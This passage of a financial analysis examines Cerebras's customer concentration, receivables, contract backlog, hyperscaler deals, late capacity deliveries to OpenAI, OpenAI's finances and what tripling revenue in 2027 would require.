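| Index for the named buyers | Q3 2025 | Q1 2026 | Q3 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MBZUAI and G42 as one buyer | 7,056 | 5,552 | 3,181 |
| MBZUAI and G42 as separate buyers | 5,096 | 4,166 | 2,649 |

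Customer concentration fell by about half on either basis, and by late 2026 Cerebras's customer base was roughly as concentrated as that of a company with three or four customers of equal size.

OpenAI's revenue explains only part of the fall in the index. Without it, the Abu Dhabi pair's share of revenue in the third quarter of 2026 rises to 68% and the index to about 4,650, still well below 7,056. Growth among the smaller buyers and lower revenue from Abu Dhabi explain the rest. Using the estimated core shares instead of the GAAP ones gives an index of about 3,400, so the warrant deductions make the fall look slightly larger than it was.

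Sales to OpenAI reduced Cerebras's customer concentration while they were small compared with sales to the Abu Dhabi pair, but by the third quarter they were large enough that further growth would increase it. If revenue from OpenAI doubled from its third-quarter level and all other sales stayed the same, the index would rise to about 3,700.

In August, UBS analyst Timothy Arcuri asked Feldman about customer concentration. Feldman replied that critics complained in 2021 that Cerebras sold only to governments, then that it had a single sovereign cloud customer, and later that it had a leading AI lab but no hyperscaler. Each time, he said, Cerebras used one success to win the next kind of customer. He expected OpenAI's share of revenue to decline over time, though OpenAI would remain important in 2027.

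The history supports Feldman's claim that Cerebras can win new kinds of customers. It is weaker evidence that customer concentration will keep falling, because one very large customer can replace another, as MBZUAI replaced G42 in 2025. OpenAI's share was also still rising in the third quarter.

The index omits the smaller buyers, but this makes little difference because they could add at most about 200 points. Together they account for 21% of revenue, and none accounts for more than 10%. A larger weakness is that the index treats all revenue as equally secure, whether it comes from OpenAI's multi-year commitment or from a pay-as-you-go customer.

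Cerebras also paid some of its customers. Komin said in August that it had temporarily leased back some of its systems from cloud customers to meet demand. He put the effect on gross margin at about five percentage points, or roughly $10 million, in the second quarter. He didn't name the customers, but G42 and MBZUAI are obvious candidates because they had bought most of Cerebras's machines. If they were involved, Cerebras depended on them for capacity as well as sales.

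### Unpaid bills

On March 31, 2026, MBZUAI owed Cerebras about $26 million (41% of receivables) and G42 owed about $8 million (13%), according to Cerebras's quarterly report. An unnamed buyer, Customer C, owed about $20 million.

Customer C owed Cerebras $20 million, up from less than about $5 million three months earlier. C's share of first-quarter revenue was below the 10% reporting threshold, so it must have contributed less than $20 million. Cerebras must therefore have billed C for some work in advance, or C still owed money from an earlier period. C could be a growing new customer, or OpenAI with bills that Cerebras had not yet credited against the loan.

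These shares predate most of OpenAI's growth, so they are a poor guide to who owed Cerebras money in late 2026. Even if all three customers had defaulted, Cerebras would have lost only about $54 million, less than 1% of the cash and investments it held at the end of June.

### New contracts in the backlog

Backlog was $25.4 billion at the end of June and $26.1 billion at the end of September, a figure that both 24/7 Wall St. and International Business Times report. An increase of $0.7 billion understates the new business, because Cerebras removes work from the backlog as it recognizes the revenue. Adding back the quarter's revenue gives a rough estimate of what customers newly committed to buy:

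- Second quarter: $25.4 billion − $25.0 billion + $0.18 billion = about $0.6 billion.
- Third quarter: $26.1 billion − $25.4 billion + $0.21 billion = about $0.9 billion.

Rounding could move each estimate by $0.1 billion in either direction. The method also adds back some pay-as-you-go revenue that was never in the backlog, but this can't matter much because all the smaller buyers together spent only $44 million. Cancellations would make the estimates too low.

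A change in the expected cost of OpenAI's data centers could cause a larger error. If Cerebras raised its cost estimate for the first 250 megawatts, or became able to estimate costs for later capacity, the backlog would grow without any customer ordering more computing.

If OpenAI's commitment did not change, other customers accounted for all of the roughly $1.5 billion in new contracts over the two quarters. Feldman said in August that in the second quarter Cerebras had signed six deals worth more than $30 million (apparently each) with customers other than OpenAI and the hyperscalers. Those deals would account for at least $180 million of that quarter's $0.6 billion in new contracts. The buyers behind the rest are unknown, and could be new customers or G42 and MBZUAI placing their next orders.

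Cerebras's backlog remains far more concentrated than its revenue. OpenAI's contract is worth more than $20 billion, and Cerebras had recognized only about $146 million of revenue from OpenAI by the end of September. OpenAI therefore still accounted for roughly 76% or more of the backlog. That share alone gives a Herfindahl index of about 5,800, nearly twice the figure for third-quarter revenue.

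This concentration will take years to show up fully in revenue. Cerebras expected to recognize 45% of its March backlog in the two years after March 2028 and another 39% after that. It has time to sign other large customers before OpenAI's contract peaks, but their contracts would have to be very large to balance it.

### Are the hyperscaler deals small?

Wheatley wrote in November that the small increase in backlog did little to settle concerns that the AWS, Oracle and Microsoft deals "are on the small side." The concern is reasonable, but the backlog is poor evidence that the deals are small.

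Microsoft signed in October, after the quarter closed, so even a $10 billion order would have added nothing to the September backlog. Oracle and Cerebras announced their deal on October 27, so it is unlikely to be in that figure either. AWS had signed by then, but its lease payments can fall outside the backlog regardless of size, and its options for more machines wouldn't count until it exercised them.

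The September backlog therefore can't show whether Microsoft's deal is large or small, and it provides very little information about the other two. If it includes a commitment from AWS, that commitment is probably no larger than the quarter's roughly $0.9 billion in new contracts.

The omissions in Cerebras's announcements are better evidence for the concern. Cerebras valued OpenAI's contract at more than $20 billion but gave no value for any hyperscaler deal. Its share price had fallen far below the offering price, so it had good reason to publish an impressive number if it had one. However, the customers may have insisted on secrecy, and Cerebras has promised more details of the Microsoft deal in 2027.

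Arcuri suggested in August that AWS could bring Cerebras $1 billion or more in 2027. Feldman agreed that AWS would account for a growing share of revenue but did not confirm the amount, so the figure is an analyst's guess. Joshua Buchalter, an analyst at TD Cowen, then asked whether sales were hard to predict because the companies would launch the service first and see how much customers used it. Feldman described where the machines would run and when the service would open but did not give a minimum purchase. AWS's eventual orders may depend heavily on how many Bedrock customers pay for speed.

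The backlog for the end of December will be the first that can include Microsoft. An increase of several billion dollars would be strong evidence that the deals are not small, provided it came from a hyperscaler and not from OpenAI exercising its option. A flat backlog would be harder to interpret, because Microsoft might be leasing machines, as AWS does, or might already have received the ones it bought.

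## Late deliveries, OpenAI's finances and the forecast for 2027

By autumn 2026, Cerebras was late delivering some of the capacity OpenAI had ordered. Cerebras earns cloud revenue only once its machines are running, so a late data center delays revenue from OpenAI. It also leaves less capacity for new cloud customers that could reduce Cerebras's reliance on OpenAI.

### What happens when a tranche is late

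Cerebras disclosed the delivery terms in its third-quarter report. They work in four steps:

1. Each tranche of capacity has a milestone date, by which Cerebras must have it ready.
2. If Cerebras misses the date, it has 30 days to cure the delay by finishing the work.
3. If the tranche is still not ready, service credits start to accrue. These reduce OpenAI's monthly fees, unless the contract excuses the delay.
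4. After 90 days, either company can cancel the late tranche.

The credits began to accrue on October 1, 2026. If they start only after the 30 days run out, Cerebras missed the milestone around the start of September. The right to cancel would then arise at the end of November if the 90 days run from the milestone, or at the end of December if they run from the first credit. Cerebras had not yet adjusted the credits for excused delays, so the final cost may be smaller.

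Cerebras expected the capacity open to cancellation in 2026 to be less than 5% of OpenAI's commitment. Five percent of 750 megawatts is 37.5 megawatts, worth about $1.0 billion over its full term at the contract's average price. Cerebras earned about $74 million of core revenue from OpenAI in the third quarter, which pays for roughly 33 to 44 megawatts at the same average price. A cancellation near the 5% limit could therefore remove about as much capacity from the contract as OpenAI was using at the time.

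Neither company has an obvious reason to cancel while fast computing is scarce. OpenAI would lose the capacity and presumably the warrant shares that vest with it. Cerebras could stop giving the credits and rent the space to someone else once it opened, perhaps at a better price, but it would lose part of its most important contract.

Late delivery also distorts measures of customer concentration. Cerebras earns nothing on late capacity, and the credits reduce what OpenAI pays for the rest, so OpenAI's share of revenue falls when Cerebras delivers late. A drop in that share over the next few quarters will be good news only if other customers are spending more in dollars.

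### The shortage of buildings

Feldman attributed the delays to shortages of land and power. He had given a similar explanation in June, calling it "a grand irony" that buildings had become the limiting factor after all the technology Cerebras and Nvidia had invented. *Cerebras stock falls as a building shortage bites* (Dina, 2026) reported that Cerebras expected its core gross margin to fall from 46.5% in the first quarter to between 36% and 38% in the second, and that its shares dropped about 10%.

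The margin was 40.6%, according to *Cerebras shares plummet 16% after results fail to impress investors* on Investing.com. Renting back machines from its customers lowered Cerebras's margin by about five points. Without that expense, the margin would have been close to its first-quarter level, so the building shortage accounts for nearly all of the decline.

By November the shortage was limiting growth as well as profit, and Komin, the finance chief, forecast flat cloud revenue for the fourth quarter. OpenAI mostly buys cloud services, so Cerebras's revenue from OpenAI is also unlikely to grow much before 2027.

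Cerebras plans to have 700 megawatts in service by mid-2027, less than the 750 megawatts it owes OpenAI by the end of 2028. The delivery dates are not public, but if Cerebras has to deliver OpenAI's capacity in three equal yearly parts, it will owe 500 megawatts by the end of 2027, leaving about 200 of the planned 700 for other customers.

The contract also gives Cerebras good reason to offer its next building to OpenAI first. Cerebras pays service credits and risks a cancellation if it keeps OpenAI waiting, but it loses only the sale if it turns away a new cloud customer. The shortage therefore most affects the customers who would make Cerebras less dependent on OpenAI.

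Producing more tokens per megawatt will help Cerebras with some customers. In November, *Cerebras launches disaggregated inference* (Talpade, 2026) announced that the company's joint system with AMD was in production and delivered five times as many tokens per megawatt. Customers who buy tokens don't care how much power Cerebras uses to produce them, so it could serve more of these customers from the same building. But OpenAI's contract is measured in megawatts, so Cerebras still owes it 750 megawatts of machines, however efficient they become.

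The shortage may last for years. Talpade cites Goldman Sachs estimates that demand for AI inference will grow 24-fold between 2026 and 2030 while data center capacity grows only 2.2-fold. Cerebras has an interest in promoting such figures, and demand can't outgrow capacity by that much unless each megawatt supports far more inference. Still, the estimates are a reason to expect that data center space will remain valuable and that customers who bring their own will be especially useful to Cerebras.

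### Which hyperscalers bring their own space

AWS will house its Cerebras systems in its own data centers, so they won't take space from OpenAI. They do need wafers and assembly, but Cerebras has been expanding its manufacturing faster than its data centers. Cerebras's revenue from AWS is more likely to be limited by how many machines AWS wants and when its service opens. Because AWS leases the systems, the revenue will arrive over several years, even if Cerebras delivers them all at once.

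Oracle will use its own data centers too, but space in them may be in heavy demand. S&P estimated earlier in 2026 that OpenAI accounted for roughly half of Oracle's backlog, which has since grown to $664 billion, according to Prior (2026), in *OpenAI Spending Worries Overshadow Cerebras*. Under the deal, Oracle instead of Cerebras has to find land and power for Cerebras's machines, while also building a great deal of capacity for OpenAI.

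It is not known whether Microsoft will put the machines in its own data centers, which would avoid the shortage, or rent capacity in Cerebras's cloud. If it rents, it will compete with OpenAI for the same buildings, and the first revenue from the deal is due before most of the new space opens.

### OpenAI's growth slows

On December 3, 2026, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI was falling short of its fourth-quarter revenue targets. Forlini (2026) summarized the report in the Fortune article *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*. OpenAI ended November with annualized revenue of roughly $50 billion, about the same as two months earlier and about 20% below its internal expectations. The Journal's anonymous sources blamed this at least partly on a poor reception for GPT-6.2, OpenAI's latest model.

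Cerebras's shares fell almost 18% the next day to $105.36, according to Prior. That implies a price of about $128 the day before. The drop erased most of the week's gain but left the shares slightly above their November 30 close of about $100.

Forlini linked the sell-off not only to OpenAI but also to turmoil at Nvidia after its chief executive, Jensen Huang, testified before the Senate Banking Committee on Thursday. Nvidia fell 8% on Friday, and CoreWeave, which rents out AI computing, fell 12%. Prior reported that Oracle fell more than 9%. Cerebras fell further than any of them. That would be expected of a company with most of its backlog from OpenAI, but a stock that has just risen by more than a quarter in three days can also fall quickly for other reasons.

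The word "stagnating" probably makes OpenAI's quarter sound worse than it was. Annualized revenue usually extends the revenue of a recent period, such as a month, to a full year, although OpenAI declined to tell Fortune how it calculates the figure. At $50 billion a year, OpenAI would take in about $12.5 billion in the fourth quarter. *曝 OpenAI 今年 Q4 营收未能跟上内部目标* (杨, 2026), a Chinese report that relays Bloomberg's figures, puts third-quarter revenue at $10 billion, nearly three times the figure a year earlier. OpenAI's revenue could therefore grow about 25% from the third quarter to the fourth and still fall far short of its target.

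OpenAI's losses are a more serious concern for its suppliers. An unnamed source told Bloomberg that OpenAI's adjusted operating margin improved from −150% in the second quarter to −109% in the third. Revenue rose by nearly half over the same period, so the margins imply adjusted losses of about $10 billion and then about $11 billion. 杨 describes the change in margin as a narrowing of losses, but in dollars OpenAI lost at least as much as before.

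Forlini cited other signs of financial strain at OpenAI. The Information had reported that the company expected to burn $45 billion in cash in 2026, more than it had planned. According to the Financial Times, it was struggling to complete a $20 billion funding round even after reducing the amount and its target valuation. However, a person familiar with its finances told Fortune that OpenAI had $130 billion on its balance sheet, and the company said its annualized revenue from businesses had doubled in the third quarter.

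If the $130 billion is all cash and OpenAI keeps burning $45 billion a year, the money will last nearly three years, until late 2029. Its payments to Cerebras will continue after that, because capacity delivered in 2028 comes with a term of three or four years. OpenAI can easily pay Cerebras in 2027, but to pay for the whole contract it will have to raise more money or reduce its losses.

Cerebras is also a small item in OpenAI's budget. With all 750 megawatts running, OpenAI would owe Cerebras $5.0 billion to $6.7 billion a year, or 10% to 13% of OpenAI's current annualized revenue. Neither Forlini nor 杨 reports any cut in OpenAI's orders for computing. The worry about OpenAI's spending is inferred from its revenue, and we think the inference is fairly weak for 2027.

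The delays make Cerebras somewhat more exposed to OpenAI's finances. OpenAI has to pay for capacity that Cerebras delivers on time, whether or not it needs it, but it can cancel a tranche that is 90 days late. If OpenAI were growing rapidly, it would probably wait for the machines, but if its sales were weak, it might prefer to cancel. Cerebras therefore has the most to lose if its construction problems coincide with a slowdown at OpenAI.

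The option on another 1.25 gigawatts is at even greater risk, because OpenAI can let it lapse at no cost. If it does, the backlog would not shrink, but investors who expected the larger order would have to lower their forecasts.

If OpenAI's finances weaken, Cerebras could also find it harder to raise money. Wheatley reported in November that the company was evaluating its financing options. Lenders to Cerebras will look closely at whether OpenAI can pay, since the OpenAI contract is the main reason Cerebras needs so many buildings.

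### The Nvidia partnership

The December 1 partnership with Nvidia, an engineering agreement to combine the two companies' machines, had lifted the shares earlier that week. The companies did not disclose financial terms, according to The News International's *NVIDIA and Cerebras team up on disaggregated AI inference for agents* (2026). There is no sign that Nvidia agreed to buy anything, so Nvidia doesn't count as a new customer, and the partnership adds no known revenue to balance OpenAI's.

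Working with Nvidia may still help Cerebras sell to customers with their own data centers. Nvidia described a reference design, a tested plan for connecting its processors and Cerebras's systems in one cluster. The companies are also exploring the use of Nvidia's standard rack architecture. A cloud provider that already runs Nvidia machines could then add Cerebras's with less engineering work. Oracle and Microsoft both run Nvidia machines, but neither has said it will use the design.

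Prior suggests that Nvidia would rather keep half of a customer's inference work on its own hardware than lose all of it to a rival. That is plausible, and Nvidia's support would then last only until it had a better chip of its own for generating answers. According to the same article, Amazon unveiled an inference chip called Trainium3SR on the day of the Nvidia announcement. If that chip generates text quickly enough, AWS will need Cerebras's machines less after the first lease.

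### What tripled revenue would require

Cerebras said in August that it planned to "more than triple revenue in 2027." In November it raised its forecast for 2026 core revenue to between $940 million and $960 million and set a 2027 target of three times the 2026 figure, according to 证券时报. Three times the $950 million midpoint is $2.85 billion. Analysts expected roughly $3 billion, according to Prior.

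Based on core revenue, a hyperscaler would have to bring in about $285 million to reach the 10% disclosure threshold. The actual threshold will probably differ because the rule uses GAAP revenue, which was about 8% lower than core revenue in the first three quarters of 2026. If that gap stayed the same, the threshold would be about $263 million.

Cerebras would earn about $250 million to $330 million in a full year from 37.5 megawatts of OpenAI's capacity. Losing late tranches of that size could offset the revenue from a hyperscaler that had just reached the 10% threshold.

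The backlog timetable suggests that most of the 2027 revenue was under contract before any hyperscaler could contribute. In its first-quarter report, Cerebras expected to recognize 16% of its $25.0 billion backlog, or $4.0 billion, in the two years to March 2028. Its forecasts for the same two years add up to at least $4.3 billion:

- about $0.76 billion for the last three quarters of 2026
- $2.85 billion for 2027
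- at least $0.71 billion for the first quarter of 2028, if revenue is no lower than in an average quarter of 2027

The two totals are not quite comparable, because backlog includes some pass-through revenue and core revenue excludes it. If OpenAI accounts for 80% of the $4.0 billion, and data center costs make up 23% of its bills, as they may have in the third quarter, about $0.7 billion would be pass-through revenue, leaving $3.3 billion, or roughly three quarters of the forecast. Warrant deductions probably have the opposite effect, since core revenue adds back the deducted amounts and backlog normally excludes them.

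On either basis, the contracts that Cerebras held in March 2026 cover most of the planned growth. It has since signed roughly $1.5 billion of new contracts, which could cover much of the rest. Cerebras could therefore come close to the tripling without the hyperscaler deals, so the tripling is poor evidence that those deals are large. The timetable also predates the late deliveries in the autumn, so some of the $4.0 billion may now arrive after March 2028.

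### OpenAI's share under different assumptions

How much the hyperscalers could reduce OpenAI's share in 2027 depends on what everyone else buys. The example below rests on these assumptions:

- Core revenue is $2.85 billion before any additional hyperscaler sales.
- G42, MBZUAI and the smaller customers together buy $0.73 billion, about what they are on course to buy in 2026.
- OpenAI supplies the rest, which is $2.12 billion if the hyperscalers buy nothing.

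If the total stays at $2.85 billion, each dollar from a hyperscaler replaces a dollar from OpenAI. This could happen if Cerebras delivered OpenAI's capacity late and sold machines to AWS or Microsoft in the meantime. If OpenAI's purchases stay at $2.12 billion, hyperscaler sales add to the total.

| Revenue from all hyperscalers in 2027 | OpenAI's share if the total is fixed | OpenAI's share if hyperscaler sales come on top |
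|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 74% |
| $285 million | 64% | 68% |
| $855 million | 44% | 57% |
| $1.5 billion | 22% | 49% |

The last column seems more realistic to us for large amounts, because OpenAI has committed to pay for its capacity and a hyperscaler's order doesn't release OpenAI from that commitment. In that case, OpenAI would still account for about half of revenue even if the hyperscalers brought in $1.5 billion, which is more than Cerebras expects from all its customers in 2026. To keep OpenAI at a third of revenue, close to its share in the third quarter of 2026, the hyperscalers would have to bring in about $3.5 billion on top of all other revenue.

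Cerebras's other existing customers could reduce its reliance on OpenAI as much as the new hyperscaler customers could. If G42, MBZUAI and the smaller buyers doubled their purchases to $1.46 billion while total revenue stayed at $2.85 billion, OpenAI's share would be 49% without any hyperscaler revenue. However, much of the $1.46 billion could come from Abu Dhabi, which would bring back Cerebras's earlier dependence on buyers there.

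The most doubtful assumption is that Cerebras can deliver $2.12 billion of service to OpenAI in one year. That is about seven times the third-quarter rate and would require an average of roughly 240 to 320 megawatts running throughout 2027. Much of the 700 megawatts won't open until close to the middle of the year. If Cerebras delivered only half of that $2.12 billion and the hyperscalers brought in $285 million, OpenAI's share of revenue would be 51%. But total revenue would then be about $2.1 billion, and Cerebras would miss its forecast by more than 25%.

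The first hyperscaler could appear in Cerebras's accounts well before the end of 2027, because quarterly reports apply the 10% threshold to a single quarter's revenue. If revenue in the first quarter of 2027 matched the $310 million to $330 million forecast for the previous quarter, a customer would need only about $32 million to reach the threshold, and one delivery of machines to Microsoft could be enough.
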